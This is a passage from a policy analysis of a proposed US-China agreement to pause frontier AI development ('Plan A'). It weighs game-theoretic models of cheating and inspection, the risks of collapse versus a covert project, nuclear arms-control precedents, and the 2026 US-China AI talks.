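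A 32% chance of discovery also means a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% from the start would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by pausing. Gan's inspectors therefore deter leaders who weigh the odds as he does, but would probably not stop an overconfident one.

He also counts a follower as successful once it passes the frozen leader. In his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Overtaking therefore matters only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

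Plan A would pause capability for five years, longer than any of these limits. But compute grows fourfold a year in Gan's example, and only about 1.6-fold a year after 2034 in Davidson's figures for Plan A. At the slower rate, compute would take about 4.7 years to grow as much as it does in 18.9 months in Gan's example, so the limit would be close to five years if nothing else changed. Slowing the growth of compute may therefore do more to preserve a pause than improving inspections.

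Plan A's principle of spreading AI widely would make an agreement harder to keep. Its shared ceiling would let China catch up before the pause, and when two countries are level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. Gan finds that cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to overpower its rival. If a six-month lead is enough, they can't cooperate at all at his main monitoring cost. A credible threat to destroy the cheater's data centres would help, but Gan's model doesn't include one, and the harshest punishment in it is a race.

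Even when both sides would gain from a pause, each will race if it expects the other to race. The model leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which could worry a government more than the cost of paying the inspectors.

### Collapse or a hidden project

Plan A estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement will break down or seriously decay over the first ten years (Friedman gives roughly 48%). It estimates around a 20% chance that a covert project will overtake the agreement or come close in the same period.

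If these risks were independent and the same every year, they would be about 6.7% and 2.2% a year. The chance of avoiding both would be 63% over five years and 40% over ten.

The author who gave the 20% figure expects a collapse to turn out better than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3. If a covert project did 1.3 times as much harm, a 20% chance of one would be as bad as a 26% chance of collapse, and collapse would still be the larger danger. Governments should therefore not focus so much on finding the last hidden chips that they neglect the quarrels and elections that could openly end the agreement.

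These estimates are hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe. If half of all agreements fail and every catastrophe follows a failure, the risk of catastrophe after a failure is 30%. Yet one of his colleagues gives a world with no slowdown only a 20% chance of a great future. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a future can be neither great nor catastrophic. Another possible reason is that a decayed agreement may still restrain both countries. The authors may also simply disagree.

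### What nuclear agreements suggest

The closest precedents are the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons and inspected each other's. The most recent, New START, allowed each country to deploy 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. It kept to the warhead limit, but the suspension effectively ended the treaty's system of inspections and notifications, according to the Indian think tank CENJOWS (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

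Other agreements have fared badly too. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Chatham House (2026) says both the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms treaties over the past 20 years.

*A short summary of AI 2040* argues against stopping AI indefinitely on the grounds that the START treaties collapsed after thirty years. But thirty years would be more than enough time for Plan A. If an agreement had a 50% chance of failing each decade, only one in eight would last thirty years, so the plan's estimate is more pessimistic than START's record alone would suggest.

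The Iran nuclear agreement justifies some of that pessimism. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and Astral Codex Ten says the agreement barely lasted two years. A new American president withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Good verification was not enough to keep the United States in an agreement its president no longer wanted. Plan A would give countries a stronger reason to stay, because a country that left could lose its new data centres, whereas the United States gave up no weapons by leaving the Iran agreement.

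Nuclear weapons are also easier to limit by treaty than AI. A limit of 1,550 warheads means much the same from one year to the next, but a fixed number of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Even without inspections, hiding a few warheads would not have let Russia destroy the United States' ability to retaliate. In Gan's main example, seven months without inspections could be long enough for a cheater to catch up in AI. AI is also useful throughout the economy, so companies will press for higher limits, while there is no comparable pressure to allow more warheads.

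On the other hand, governments have never feared that their own missiles would turn on them. If leaders came to fear this from their own AI, they would have a reason to keep the agreement even when they distrusted each other.

### Settling disputes short of destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half of a deal because it explains in detail how governments could watch and destroy each other's compute, but leaves disputes over how that compute is used to bargaining and threats. The paper asks whether these disputes would mean a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" for the world.

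Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would. The critic doubts that a similar system could easily be added to Plan A, because any procedure that suited the United States would tend to displease China. With two main members there is no natural majority, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

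The evidence would be less clear than in a nuclear crisis. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can, but judging whether a new training method is too dangerous might depend on a panel of experts who disagree.

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he imagines to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs kept in constant contact about who would do what. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together like this, which might resolve many small disputes before they reached a president. But nobody doubted that the wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after that enemy was defeated.

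Nuclear treaties had no all-powerful judge either. New START and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles each had a standing commission where the two countries could raise complaints, although Deep Cuts says the INF body proved ineffective at dealing with violations. These commissions worked with agreed numbers and definitions, so they mostly had to establish what each country had done. Plan A's regulators would also have to set rules for methods that nobody had foreseen.

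It would help if both countries agreed to suspend use of a new method whenever either government objected to it, until their experts had studied it and a decision was made. Neither would need a third country's vote, and both would lose the use of the method in the meantime. A country could still abuse the rule to block a method that would benefit its rival more, but that would be less dangerous than two presidents exchanging threats while companies went ahead with the method.

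### The talks so far

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on its development. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

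On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force and China is not a party to it, so it gives Beijing no assurance that American companies will slow down.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling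 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline for the next exchange. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not discuss a definition of superintelligence. Bessent later said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), refers more generally to keeping AI under human control.

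Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) think Trump has gained little from three summits in one year, while Beijing has achieved its aim of keeping the talks going. The military pledge is also much easier to make than Plan A's promises, because neither government has to admit inspectors or give up any chips.

Still, the talks resemble the gradual route that some of Plan A's critics prefer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable, but sees room for narrow talks on extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections. The measures he considers worthwhile include crisis hotlines, common tests for catastrophic capabilities,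 human control over the use of nuclear weapons and managed access to declared civilian data centres. The two governments have started on some of these measures, but neither has offered the other access to a data centre.

The current talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expect to meet again in Miami in December. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year Plan A's agreement would begin, so another president would probably have to sign it and at least one more would have to keep it.
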